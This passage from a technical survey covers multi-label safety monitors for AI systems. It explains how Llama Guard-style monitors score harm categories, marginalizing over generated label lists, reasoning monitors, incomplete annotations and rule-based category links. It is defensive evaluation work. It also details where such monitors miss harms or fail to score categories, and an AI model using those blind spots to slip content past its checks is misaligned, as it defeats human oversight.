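The category codes have no such score. Mozilla.ai's software for running the monitor, documented in *Llama Guard*, returns the codes and leaves the score field empty.

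The first Llama Guard also had little opportunity to learn which categories occur together. Its output format allowed lists of several categories, but its training data apparently contained none. The category counts for its 13,997 annotated prompts, including the safe ones, add up to exactly 13,997, so each prompt had only one category.

### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose a monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.40. It writes "safe" and stops, so the model never computes which codes would have followed "unsafe". The probability of the weapons category could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40. If the threshold for reporting a category is 1/6, the operator can't tell whether to report weapons.

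An "unsafe" output also gives incomplete information about the monitor's confidence. The earlier monitor with no fixed category order assigned a probability of 0.30 to violence alone, 0.10 to weapons alone, 0.20 to each of the two orders in which it could list both, and 0.20 to "safe".

A greedy monitor always writes the most probable next token. Here it writes "unsafe" (probability 0.80), then "violence" (0.625), and then stops (0.60). The 0.625 is the probability that violence comes first on an unsafe list. The probability that violence appears anywhere is 0.70, and the probability that weapons appears, which the monitor didn't write, is 0.50.

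An operator who saved the probabilities of the rejected options at each step could work out the 0.50 for weapons, but not the 0.70 for violence. Part of the 0.70 comes from the list "weapons, violence", and the operator can't calculate that part because the monitor never explored what it would write after "weapons". With more categories, the same problem affects categories that the monitor didn't write. Some standard software saves only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote.

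### One label at a time

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues examined these step-by-step probabilities in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: tweets labeled with 11 emotions (SemEval), online comments labeled with emotions (GoEmotions), Reddit comments labeled with moral values (MFRC), and synthetic puzzles about the contents of boxes. Each prompt included ten solved examples.

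At each step, the models tended to put nearly all the probability on one label, especially if they were large or fine-tuned. On SemEval, the models wrote another label but not the second-ranked one in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. If the second-ranked label didn't come next, the model usually never wrote it. The label that came next instead often had a probability near zero one step earlier. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

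They conclude that language models classify labels one at a time, and that the probabilities at any one step don't reflect the model's confidence in each label. But a perfectly calibrated model could produce much of this pattern if it wrote labels in a fixed order. For example, a model that is certain of both anger and joy and always lists labels alphabetically should give anger a probability near 1 at the first step and joy a probability near 0. When the prompts listed the labels alphabetically, 96.4% of the 8-billion-parameter models' predictions followed that order. A label's low probability at the first step may therefore mean that the model will list it later, rather than that the model considers it unlikely to apply.

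The label probabilities also barely indicated when a list would end, since they looked much the same before the last label as before an earlier one. However, Ma and colleagues measured them at the start of a label, while the punctuation after a label determines whether the list continues. To see how close the monitor came to adding another category, an operator can use the probability of a comma after the last label.

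### Alternatives to the first step

Ma and colleagues then compared several ways of getting a score for every label. They judged each method partly by its distance from human opinion, the gap between each label's score and the share of annotators who chose it, summed over all labels. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions, and for BERT, a much smaller model trained on the task. F1 is averaged over items.

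| Method | GoEmotions distance | GoEmotions F1 | MFRC distance | MFRC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written list, scored as yes or no | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| first step, compared with "none" | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| highest probability at any step | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| separate question per label | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| comparison of every pair of labels | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
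| trained BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Taking each label's highest probability across all steps requires no extra computation and did at least as well as the generated list on both datasets. It is only a rule of thumb, because the probabilities at different steps depend on different earlier labels. It also can't help when a monitor like Llama Guard writes "safe" and stops.

Asking separate questions gave the best F1 of the Llama methods on GoEmotions but did worse than the written list on MFRC. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was clearly worse than the highest-probability method on both datasets. Each test set had only 200 items, so the smaller differences may be chance. BERT's lead is much larger, partly because of training, since the Llama model was given only ten examples. But BERT also beat a fine-tuned Llama on both measures.

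### Adding up the possible lists

Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, tested three scores on safety monitors:

- The *conditional* score is the probability of a category's code at the point where the monitor writes it, given everything before it.
- The *joint* score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including that code.
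- The *marginal* score adds up the probabilities of all the answers that contain the code.

For the five possible answers above, the scores are:

| Score | Violence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| conditional | 0.625 | none |
| joint | 0.50 | none |
| marginal | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Computing the marginal score exactly is impractical for long taxonomies. With 14 categories in any order, there are about 237 billion possible lists. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore use a search that follows only the likely ones:

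1. Start from the prompt and get the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99.
3. Add each of these tokens to the text in turn. If the text now ends with a category code, add the probability of the whole path so far to that category's score.
4. Continue from each new text in the same way.
5. Stop following a path when the answer ends, when it reaches a maximum length, or when its probability falls below one in ten million.

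In the example, the search reaches weapons by two paths. The monitor writes weapons first with probability 0.80 × 0.375, or 0.30, and after violence with probability 0.80 × 0.625 × 0.40, or 0.20, for a total of 0.50. The search can count a code before finishing a list, because the probability of a path already covers every way of continuing it.

If a model writes digits one at a time, a search that counts S1 as soon as it reaches the "1" will also count the beginnings of S10 to S14 as S1. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) avoids this kind of error by arranging the labels in a tree, in which each complete path spells out exactly one label.

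### What the marginal scores improved

Praharaj and Kasundra tested Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,300 synthetic items and on BeaverTails. They report micro-F1 and *AUC*. AUC is the probability that a random item in a category scores higher for that category than a random item outside it, averaged over categories. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

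| Model and dataset | F1, greedy | F1, marginal | AUC, conditional | AUC, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, synthetic | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3, synthetic | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.934 |
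| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

Marginal scores did better in every row. Joint scores had almost the same AUC as conditional ones, which makes sense because both lack a value for categories the monitor didn't write.

Theory predicts the improvement in F1, because optimizing micro-F1 requires applying one shared threshold to the marginal probabilities, while a greedy list approximates the best report for exact match. Adding up the probabilities of all lists that contain a category gives the monitor's own marginal probability for that category. In the example, a shared threshold of 0.45 would report both violence and weapons, while the greedy list contains only violence.

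An operator can also apply the earlier cost thresholds to the same scores in each category. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves that if the probabilities are estimates and the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, the extra loss is at most the average error in those estimates.

The larger gains in AUC occur because a monitor that scores every unwritten category zero can't rank a near miss above an obviously harmless item. If its lists include a category in 58% of the items where it applies and in 3% of the others, a score based only on whether the category is listed would have an AUC of (1 + 0.58 − 0.03) / 2, or about 0.78. That is close to the conditional score's 0.777 for Llama Guard 3, so the conditional probabilities may have added little information beyond the list.

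### Limits of the evidence

The gains in F1 are less certain than the gains in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Praharaj and Kasundra don't explain how they chose the thresholds for F1, and thresholds tuned on the test items would exaggerate the improvement.

Language models wrote the synthetic items, and three language models checked the labels. Every item was meant to violate at least two or three categories, so the set can't be used to measure how many false alarms the method raises on harmless messages. It also favors methods that find additional harms, while most harmful messages in the safety datasets described earlier contain only one harm. On BeaverTails, which has human labels, the F1 gain for Llama Guard 3 was 3 points, compared with 7 on the synthetic set. All three models are small and date from 2024.

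The search also discards some of the probabilities that an operator with a low threshold would need. If "safe" has a probability of 0.995, the search never follows "unsafe", and every category scores exactly zero. Another rule ends a branch when the probability of ending the answer is above 0.7. That branch would then add nothing to the score of a category with a 0.25 chance of coming next, although 0.25 is above a threshold of 1/6. Loosening these rules would recover more of the probability but take more computation.

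### Monitors that reason first

Many newer monitors write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes their probabilities harder to use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when they limited false alarms to 1% of safe items, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

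A model's confidence tends to grow as it reasons, even when its verdict is wrong. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Asking the models to state their confidence in words worked even worse, and on several datasets it caught nothing at the 1% limit.

For a monitor that reasons, a category's true marginal probability depends on all the reasoning it might have written, as well as all the lists. No search can cover all that reasoning, so the operator would have to run the monitor several times and average the results. Even then, the average may reveal little about the monitor's confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a 3-billion-parameter reasoning monitor and found that generating new reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Each run took about ten seconds. One possible explanation, from *Do Safety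 Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), is that training rewards reasoning that supports the verdict, so the model may mostly be justifying an answer it would have given anyway.

An operator can instead skip the reasoning and read the probabilities directly. Chegini and colleagues did this by adding the beginning of the answer to the prompt, so the next token had to be the verdict. They found that combining the scores obtained with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of each. These experiments cover only the overall verdict, and apparently no one has published a test of marginal category scores on a reasoning monitor.

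### What each method costs

For a monitor with 14 categories, the main options compare as follows:

| Method | Work per message | New training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| add up possible lists | one reading, plus a few tokens per branch | no | drops unlikely categories |
| write many lists and count | one reading, plus one list per sample | no | misses rare categories |
| one question per category | 14 readings, one token each | not if the monitor accepts single categories | loses combinations |
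| separate score output | one reading | yes | needs labeled data for each category |

Adding up list probabilities takes little compute when the monitor is confident, because few branches remain. If only one token remains at each step, the search follows a single path and gives almost no information beyond the written list. Ambiguous messages take more compute, but the extra information is also most useful for them. Counting sampled lists is simpler but less precise. With 100 samples, a category with a probability of 0.01 would appear in none of the lists 37% of the time.

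Asking about one category at a time gives a probability that the operator can compare directly with a threshold. Inan and colleagues obtained Llama Guard's category scores this way, by putting a single category in the prompt and reading the first token. They had prepared the model for this during training by sometimes removing the violated categories from the prompt and changing the answer to "safe".

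However, asking about each category separately can change what a category means. The first Llama Guard's "criminal planning" category applies only if no other category fits, and the monitor can't apply that rule if the prompt contains no other categories. Separate questions also take more computation than they appear to. Llama Guard's prompt puts the categories before the conversation, so the model has to process the conversation again for each category, whereas all the branches of a list search can share one pass over it.

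Kumar provides some evidence that separate questions are worth asking, using language models that fill in masked words. When one prompt asked about all the labels together, the first answer was "yes" for 99.4% of GoEmotions items and for every item in a set of news articles. Separate questions raised macro-F1 on the news articles from 10.9 to 38.2, with almost no change in micro-F1. Monitors like Llama Guard write from left to right instead, so they may not gain as much. Praharaj and Kasundra didn't include separate questions in their comparison, so it is unclear whether their search beats the simplest alternative.

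The first token can reduce the computation either method needs. Every list that names a category begins with "unsafe", so no category's marginal score can exceed the probability of "unsafe". If the lowest category threshold is 1/6, the operator can skip either method for any message whose probability of "unsafe" is below 1/6. If 2% of messages remain and each needs 14 questions, the average is 0.28 extra questions per message. With separate questions the shortcut is approximate, because the answers can disagree with the original verdict.

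A developer who can retrain the monitor can add an output that scores each category. The monitor can still write text. *CLSGen* (2026), for example, combines a probability output with written explanations. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned classifiers with prompted language models on news topics and medical codes. The best fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate, better calibrated and considerably faster, even when the language models had access to similar labeled examples. A score output is therefore the best choice for an operator with enough labeled data. The other methods suit monitors that the operator can't retrain or whose categories change often.

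Whatever the method, the operator should check calibration separately for each category. The usual measure can hide large errors when a harm is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 messages for such a harm. It correctly scores 990 near zero and gives the other ten a score of 0.9, but only five of those ten contain the harm. The average error over all messages is 0.004, although the ten high scores are too high by 0.4. Henning and colleagues propose giving equal weight to the predictions above and below the threshold, which raises the measured error to about 0.2.

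## Whether the recorded labels include every harm present

To check calibration for each category, or to compute the losses in the earlier sections, an operator needs test items labeled for every category. Each loss compares the monitor's report with the true label set, but a test can only use the set that annotators recorded. Many annotators record just one harm per item, usually the most prominent.

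Suppose a message contains violence and weapons, but the annotator recorded only violence. The table shows how two reports score against the true set of harms and against the recorded set.

| Report | Exact match, true set | F, true set | Exact match, recorded set | F, recorded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence, weapons | yes | 1 | no | 0.67 |
| violence | no | 0.67 | yes | 1 |

If an item contains two harms but its recorded labels omit one of them, weapons, a monitor that finds both harms fails on exact match, and its correct report of weapons counts as a false alarm. A monitor that finds only the labeled harm gets a perfect score despite missing weapons.

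*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* reports a benchmark in which 35.17% of unsafe items have several categories. If annotators had recorded only one category for each item, a monitor that identified every harm could have matched at most 64.8% of the unsafe sets exactly. A monitor that only flags whether an item is unsafe would avoid this problem, because one recorded category is enough to mark the item as unsafe.

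Single-category annotation is still common. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million training instances for monitors that check images and conversations about them. Its taxonomy has 15 harm categories, but each instance gets at most one.

### How one label per item makes harms look exclusive

In the worked message, weapons never appear without violence. Suppose many such messages go to annotators who each record one of the harms present, chosen at random:

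| | Violence | Weapons | Extremism | Violence and weapons together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is present | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Probability that it is recorded | 0.27 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0 |

If annotators record only one harm per example, two harms that often occur together will seem to rule each other out. This dependence comes only from the annotation. A classifier chain trained on these labels would learn that violence excludes weapons, and a monitor that generates a list of categories would learn to stop after one.

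If its training treats unmarked categories as absent, a monitor that scores each category separately would learn the lower row. It would then report nothing instead of violence at a threshold of 1/2, and violence alone instead of all three harms at a threshold of 1/6.

An operator could correct the scores if annotators chose at random which harm to record. Weapons are recorded in about 42% of the cases where they are present, so dividing the score of 0.165 by 0.42 would recover 0.39. This works only if the 42% applies to every message, but annotators who record the most prominent harm may record weapons when a message is mainly about weapons and leave them out when a threat mentions a gun in passing.

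Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* that a model represented handbags differently when they were the most prominent object in a photograph than when they were present but not recorded in the labels. A model trained only on the prominent cases therefore learns a poor representation of the others.

### A test with complete labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, used cheap labels for training and complete ones for testing. Their three datasets cover user prompts (Q-A-MLL and H-X-MLL) and model responses (R-A-MLL), with 15 categories including "none of the above". For each of 88,762 training items, one of six experts chose the most prominent category. For 15,063 evaluation items, ten annotators each selected every category that applied, and a majority vote produced 24,034 positive labels, or about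 1.6 per item. (The splits listed in the paper's appendix add up to only 10,000 evaluation items, which would make it 2.4.)

Kou and colleagues compared their detector, LEPL-MLL, with an earlier one, SLDRO. They report that SLDRO performs well when scored against single labels but less well against complete ones. Their main measure is *mean average precision*. To compute it, they rank all items by score for each category, average the precision at each item that truly belongs to the category, and then average over categories. Against the complete labels of Q-A-MLL, LEPL-MLL scored 0.503 and SLDRO 0.445.

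The gap between LEPL-MLL and SLDRO nearly disappears if only each detector's highest-scoring category counts. That category was wrong for 26.6% of items with LEPL-MLL and 27.5% with SLDRO. When both detectors used a DeepSeek model as their base, SLDRO's top category was wrong slightly less often (34.4% against 34.8%), although its mean average precision was lower (0.321 against 0.366). Scoring only one category per item can therefore hide or even reverse a difference in how well detectors find the other categories.

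The comparison also included general-purpose language models, which scored lower in average precision:

| Model | Q-A-MLL | R-A-MLL | H-X-MLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEPL-MLL | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.27 | about 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.22 | about 0.15 |

These numbers are weak evidence that language models recognize fewer harms. Both models are old, and neither was trained on this taxonomy. Kou and colleagues also converted the models' answers to zeros and ones, while average precision rewards finely graded scores.

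### When guessed labels help

LEPL-MLL fills in the unmarked categories in its training data with *pseudo-labels*, which are a model's guesses. It first scores each training item on every category and moves the scores of similar items closer together. It then marks the highest-scoring items in each category until the category is as frequent as in the fully labeled validation set. On Q-A-MLL, these two steps raised mean average precision from 0.437 to 0.483, and a further step that links the categories raised it to 0.503. Each result comes from a single training run.

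Kou and colleagues also offer a theorem in favor of pseudo-labels. Let ξ be the highest probability, over all items and categories, that a training label is wrong. An earlier result gives a number of training examples that is enough to reach a chosen Hamming loss. Leaving out smaller terms, that number is proportional to

1 / log(2 / (1 + ξ))

Reducing ξ from 0.5 to 0.2 divides the number by about 1.8. According to the theorem, training on pseudo-labels gives an expected Hamming loss no higher than treating every unmarked category as absent does.

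The proof assumes that the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as the labels they replace, which a developer would need to check. It also compares only how many examples are *enough* for each method. A method with a weaker guarantee can still do better in practice, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow even if the assumption holds.

The assumption is doubtful for rare harms. If a harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 items, treating it as absent wherever it is unmarked gives a wrong label at most 0.1% of the time. A model that wrongly adds the harm to 1% of items makes at least ten times as many errors. LEPL-MLL limits such additions by matching the frequencies in the validation set, but 2,000 validation items have a 14% chance of containing no case of this harm. The method would then mark no training items as containing it.

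Wrongly added labels may also do more damage than missing ones. *Class-Distribution-Aware Pseudo Labeling for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which discarding unreliable positive pseudo-labels improved the model, while discarding unreliable negative ones made it worse. The paper suggests this is because absent labels far outnumber present ones, which makes a model sensitive to false positives but robust to false negatives.

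### Union and majority votes

When several annotators label each item, the recorded labels also depend on how their answers are combined. *Aegis2.0* used three language models to label model responses. A majority vote decided whether a response was unsafe, and each unsafe response received every category that any of the three had named. The project's human annotators were instead told to select the smallest set of categories and avoid overlap where possible.

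*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore. Three language models answered yes or no for each of six categories, and a category applied if at least two said yes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* was stricter, accepting labels only if three models agreed on the verdict and all the categories. It sent the other 12,327 of 32,460 items to people.

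Suppose 100 of 10,000 unsafe items contain a rare harm. Each of three models notices it half the time and wrongly names it in 1% of the other items. If the models' errors are independent, the rules give these labels:

| Rule | Correct labels | False labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| any model (union) | 88 | 294 | 382 |
| at least two (majority) | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| all three | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The union makes the harm look almost four times as common as it is, and more than three quarters of its labels are false. Nearly all of the majority vote's labels are correct, but it makes the harm look about half as common as it is. In practice, models share many errors, so the two rules differ less. Aegis2.0 left out a fourth model partly because its labels closely tracked those of two others.

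The rules change overlap even more. If an item contains two such harms, the union records both with probability 0.77, the majority vote with probability 0.25, and unanimity with probability 0.02. The union can also create overlap when models disagree only about names. If one model labels a message a threat, another labels it harassment and the third labels it violence, the union records three harms and the majority vote records none. A monitor trained on union labels may then learn that these categories occur together, while training on single labels teaches it that they exclude each other.

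Neither rule suits every target loss. For a subtle harm where a miss is very serious, a developer may accept the union's false labels to keep more of the true cases. False labels are more harmful for exact match, because one extra category makes the whole set wrong. Storing each annotator's answers is safer than storing only the combined label, because the developer can then change the rule later. SLDRO, for example, trains on the average of the annotators' answers, so a category that two of three annotators chose has a target of 0.67.

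### Testing and training with incomplete labels

The most direct remedy is to label a test sample exhaustively, even if the training data stay incomplete. If annotators answer yes or no for each category, as the models did for RabakBench, a blank can't be confused with a "no". Language models can do part of this work. Chua and colleagues compared their models' labels with the consensus of six people on 50 examples and found chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

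Even exhaustive labels contain mistakes. One of Kou and colleagues' prompts is a question about how to get someone's bank account information without their knowledge. Its reference labels are illegal activity and fraud, but not privacy violation, so when their detector flagged a privacy violation, it counted as a false alarm. The labels for another prompt, about whether a famous singer used to be a stripper, include illegal activity and hateful or violent content. All 16 annotators in the project were men from universities in one country, and a majority vote can't correct errors that most of them share.

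During training, a developer can treat unmarked categories as unknown instead of absent. Leaving them out of the loss doesn't work when each item has one positive label and no negative ones, because a monitor can then minimize the loss by giving every category a probability of 1. The usual solution is to estimate a *soft target* between 0 and 1 for each unmarked category. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) uses soft targets to derive an estimate of the loss that is correct on average, and concludes that one positive label per item is enough to train a multi-label model.

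Much of this research assumes that the recorded label is random. Jin and colleagues tested the more realistic case, where the label depends on prominence, using COCO, a collection of fully labelled photographs. They kept one label per training image, chosen in three ways to imitate prominence, and tested on complete labels. The table gives mean average precision on a 100-point scale.

| Training | Most confidently recognized object | Largest object | Best match to a caption |
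|---|---|---|---|
| all labels | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| one label, ordinary cross-entropy | 56.3 | 46.1 | 62.7 |
| one label, soft targets | 69.8 | 58.4 | 70.8 |

Soft targets recovered between 37% and 59% of the precision lost by training on one label, depending on how Jin and colleagues chose that label. Soft targets don't remove the need for complete labels, since Jin and colleagues used a fully labeled validation set to select the final model. The targets should be soft because only 16.8% of the extra candidates the method found were really present, compared with 1.5% of random guesses. Turning all of the candidates into firm labels would have added about five false labels for each true one.

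Soft targets also don't show which harms occur together. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) notes that filling in missing labels from learned correlations fails when each item has only one label. An operator who needs exact sets therefore needs at least some training items with complete labels.

If only single-label test data are available, an operator can score the order of the categories instead of the reported set. *Ranking loss* is the share of pairs of one present and one absent category that the monitor puts in the wrong order. Suppose the message with violence and weapons is labeled only "violence". A monitor that scores violence highest, at 0.9, and weapons at 0.8 has a ranking loss of 0, so it is not penalized for finding the second harm. If it scores weapons above violence, it gets one pair wrong, which with 14 categories is a loss of 1/13, or about 0.08.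 Exact match would count the whole report as wrong.

Mean average precision is also based on ranking, but it offers less protection against missing labels. It compares messages within a category, so a message that involves weapons but lacks the weapons label still counts as a false alarm if it ranks high for weapons. No ranking measure determines where an operator should set the thresholds.

Recall is also usable, because a recorded harm that the monitor misses is a real miss. It will probably look too high, since prominent harms should be easier to find than hidden ones. Precision is harder to interpret, because an apparent false alarm may correctly report an unrecorded harm. An operator can measure false alarms on messages that annotators have confirmed as harmless, and use the exhaustively labeled sample to measure how often the monitor names the wrong harm in the other messages.

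## Whether linking categories helps or hurts the detection of rare failures

Even a fully labeled dataset contains few examples of a rare harm. If the rare harm usually occurs together with a common one, a monitor can treat the common harm as evidence of the rare one. This link should help the monitor detect the rare harm when the two occur together, but it may also make the monitor miss the rare harm when it occurs alone.

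### What a rare category can borrow

Suppose a common harm applies to 5% of messages. A rare harm has a probability of 0.02 when the common one is present and 0.0001 when it is absent, or about 0.0011 overall. A message now contains wording that is 200 times as likely with the rare harm as without it, which multiplies the odds of the rare harm by 200. The result depends on what the monitor knew before:

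| Monitor | Probability before the wording | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| no link | 0.0011 | 0.18 |
| link, common harm present | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| link, common harm absent | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

If the message contains both harms and the threshold is 1/2, only the linked monitor catches the rare one. A separate classifier for the rare harm could in principle learn to look for signs of the common harm in the same text, but only from a handful of examples. The classifier for the common harm has thousands, and the link makes what it learns from them available for detecting the rare harm.

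Some links between categories follow from their definitions and don't have to be learned from data. Instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm content, so a monitor that flags the first should always flag the second.

Training a model on several categories together can help even when the categories are unrelated. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* attributes part of this benefit to the James–Stein effect. When someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities, pulling all the estimates toward zero can reduce the total error. In the paper's simulations with unrelated labels, the gain was very slight unless there were many labels or very few examples.

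Total error is the wrong measure for detecting rare harms. Pulling scores toward zero reduces total error because most categories don't apply to most items, but it also lowers a rare harm's score when that harm is present and the score should go up.

### Rules between categories

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) builds links from written rules. It takes scores from existing monitors for each category and for the overall verdict "unsafe". *Direct rules*, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", connect a category to the verdict. *Indirect rules*, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm", connect two categories. Each rule has a weight that reflects its importance.

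The method then goes through every combination of yes and no answers for the categories and the verdict, and calculates a value for each:

value = (product of the scores for its answers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

The first factor treats the scores as independent, and the second favors combinations that obey the rules. The final probability is the share of the total value that belongs to combinations with the answer "unsafe":

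P(unsafe | x) = (sum of the values with "unsafe") / (sum of all values)

The same calculation works for any category. Suppose a monitor scores a text 0.40 for self-harm instructions and 0.30 for self-harm, which the definitions rule out. With only the indirect rule, at a weight of 2, the four combinations are:

| Instructions | Self-harm | Product of scores | Obeys the rule | Value | Share of total |
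|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.42 | yes | 3.10 | 0.55 |
| no | yes | 0.18 | yes | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| yes | no | 0.28 | no | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| yes | yes | 0.12 | yes | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The rule raises the probability of self-harm from 0.30 to 0.40, but it lowers the probability of self-harm instructions from 0.40 to 0.21. On its own, a rule of this form can never raise the probability of the more specific category, because the only combination it makes less likely includes that category. The specific category is usually the rarer one, so adding a rule based on the categories' definitions can reduce recall for the rarer category. An operator can avoid this by using the earlier fix for severity levels, which only adds the broader label.

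R²-Guard outputs only the probability of "unsafe", which direct rules can raise. In Kang and Li's example, the rules raised it from 0.48 to 0.63. The number of combinations doubles with each added category, so Kang and Li also built a faster version that divides the categories into loosely related groups and applies the rules one group at a time. It needed 6% of the original version's reasoning time and gave a probability of 0.65 on the same example.

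Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with taking the largest category score, using the same three underlying monitors for both. They measured *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Over six datasets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869, and taking the largest score averaged 0.816.

R²-Guard scored highest on every dataset, by margins of 0.021 to 0.105. The largest gain was on a benchmark that Kang and Li built themselves, where R²-Guard scored 0.758 and taking the largest of the three monitors' scores gave 0.653. Llama Guard alone scored 0.737 there, so most of the gain recovered what taking the largest score had lost.

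The gains also don't seem to depend on knowing which harms really occur together. Kang and Li learned the rule weights both from real labeled texts and from randomly generated category scores, labeled "unsafe" whenever any score was above 0.5. In the random data, categories were related only through the written implications, yet both methods performed about equally well on the two datasets where Kang and Li compared them.

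The gain more likely comes from direct rules adding up moderate scores. Suppose the verdict and four categories all score 0.40, and each category has a direct rule with a weight of 2. The probability of "unsafe" then rises to 0.78, while the largest score stays at 0.40. This helps if several harms are plausible, but weak scores add up too. Fourteen categories scoring only 0.10 each would raise a verdict of 0.40 to 0.70.

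*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later rule-based monitor designed to avoid this accumulation. A language model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request is harmful" or "the response refused", and a logic program combines these probabilities using written rules. The monitor acts on the strongest single rule, so many weak rules can't trigger it together.

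The team tested PL-Guard on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Its final response gave harmful help on 1 unsafe prompt (0.5%), compared with 12 (6.0%) when a language model judged the responses without explicit rules. But PL-Guard wrongly refused or limited its answer on 36 safe prompts (14.4%), compared with 13 (5.2%) with the language-model judge. Increasing the number of facts from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from four to one, and increasing it to 24 made no further difference.

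*ShieldAgent (2025)* applies weighted rules to the actions of AI agents. It groups the rules by action, so the monitor checks only the rules for the action the agent is about to take.

The R²-Guard and PL-Guard results both concern harm in general, so they don't show whether the rules made the monitor better or worse at finding a rare harm.

### Links learned from data

A monitor can also learn the links between categories from labeled examples. Kou and colleagues added a module to their toxicity detector that counts how often each pair of categories occurs together and uses the counts as connection strengths in a network. The module starts with a numerical representation of each category's name and, in two rounds, mixes it with the representations of neighboring categories. The resulting representations serve as the category classifiers, so categories that often occur together end up with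 similar classifiers.

The table shows the effect of adding the module. Higher average precision and lower ranking loss are better.

| Dataset | Average precision without links | With links | Ranking loss without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-A-MLL | 0.483 | 0.503 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| H-X-MLL | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| R-A-MLL | 0.291 | 0.306 | 0.113 | 0.087 |

The improvement in average precision is consistent, but it is an average over 15 categories. A gain of 0.020 could mean that every category improved by 0.020, that one improved by 0.30 while the others stayed the same, or that the common categories improved while a rare one got worse.

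The links may also account for only part of the improvement. Kou and colleagues counted the pairs in their fully labeled validation set, so the module added information that the single-label training data lacked. There is little of that information for a rare harm. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 items, a validation set of 2,000 items would contain about two examples, and those two would determine all of the harm's links.

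Evidence from other fields is more informative about rare labels. Kementchedjhieva and Chalkidis (2023), in *An Exploration of Encoder-Decoder Approaches to Multi-Label Classification*, compared ways of labeling legal and medical documents with the same pretrained language model. One version had a separate output for each label, and another generated the labels as a list. A third processed all the labels together before scoring them, so that each label's score could depend on the other labels. The table gives macro-F1 for the more detailed of two taxonomies.

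| Documents | Labels per document | Separate outputs | Written list | Labels processed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 1.5 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| EU laws | 4.5 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| biomedical articles | 8.9 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| hospital records | 10.1 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 |

On the hospital records, linking the labels raised macro-F1 by about 9 points. The written list raised micro-F1, which depends mostly on common labels, by only 0.7 points, so rare labels probably gained the most. But both linked versions also used a part of the language model that the version with separate outputs did not, which may explain some of the improvement.

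The gains from linking are smaller when documents have fewer labels. Linking added only 1 to 2 points on the UK laws, which safety data resemble most because most harmful messages in the datasets described earlier carry a single harm. *LabelCoRank (2025)* also reports that using co-occurrence to select candidate labels improves the prediction of rare ones, particularly in datasets with many labels.

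A low correlation between two harms is weaker evidence against linking them when one is much rarer than the other, because the difference in frequency limits how high the correlation can be. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal (2026)* reports correlations near zero for most pairs of labels in a dataset of polarizing texts, apart from 0.4 between ethnic and religious targets. The most common label applies to 35.7% of the English texts and the rarest, gender or sexuality, to 2.2%. Even if every text with the rarest label also had the most common one, their correlation would be only 0.20. To find out whether linking could help detect a rare harm, an operator should check how often the common harm is present when the rare one is.

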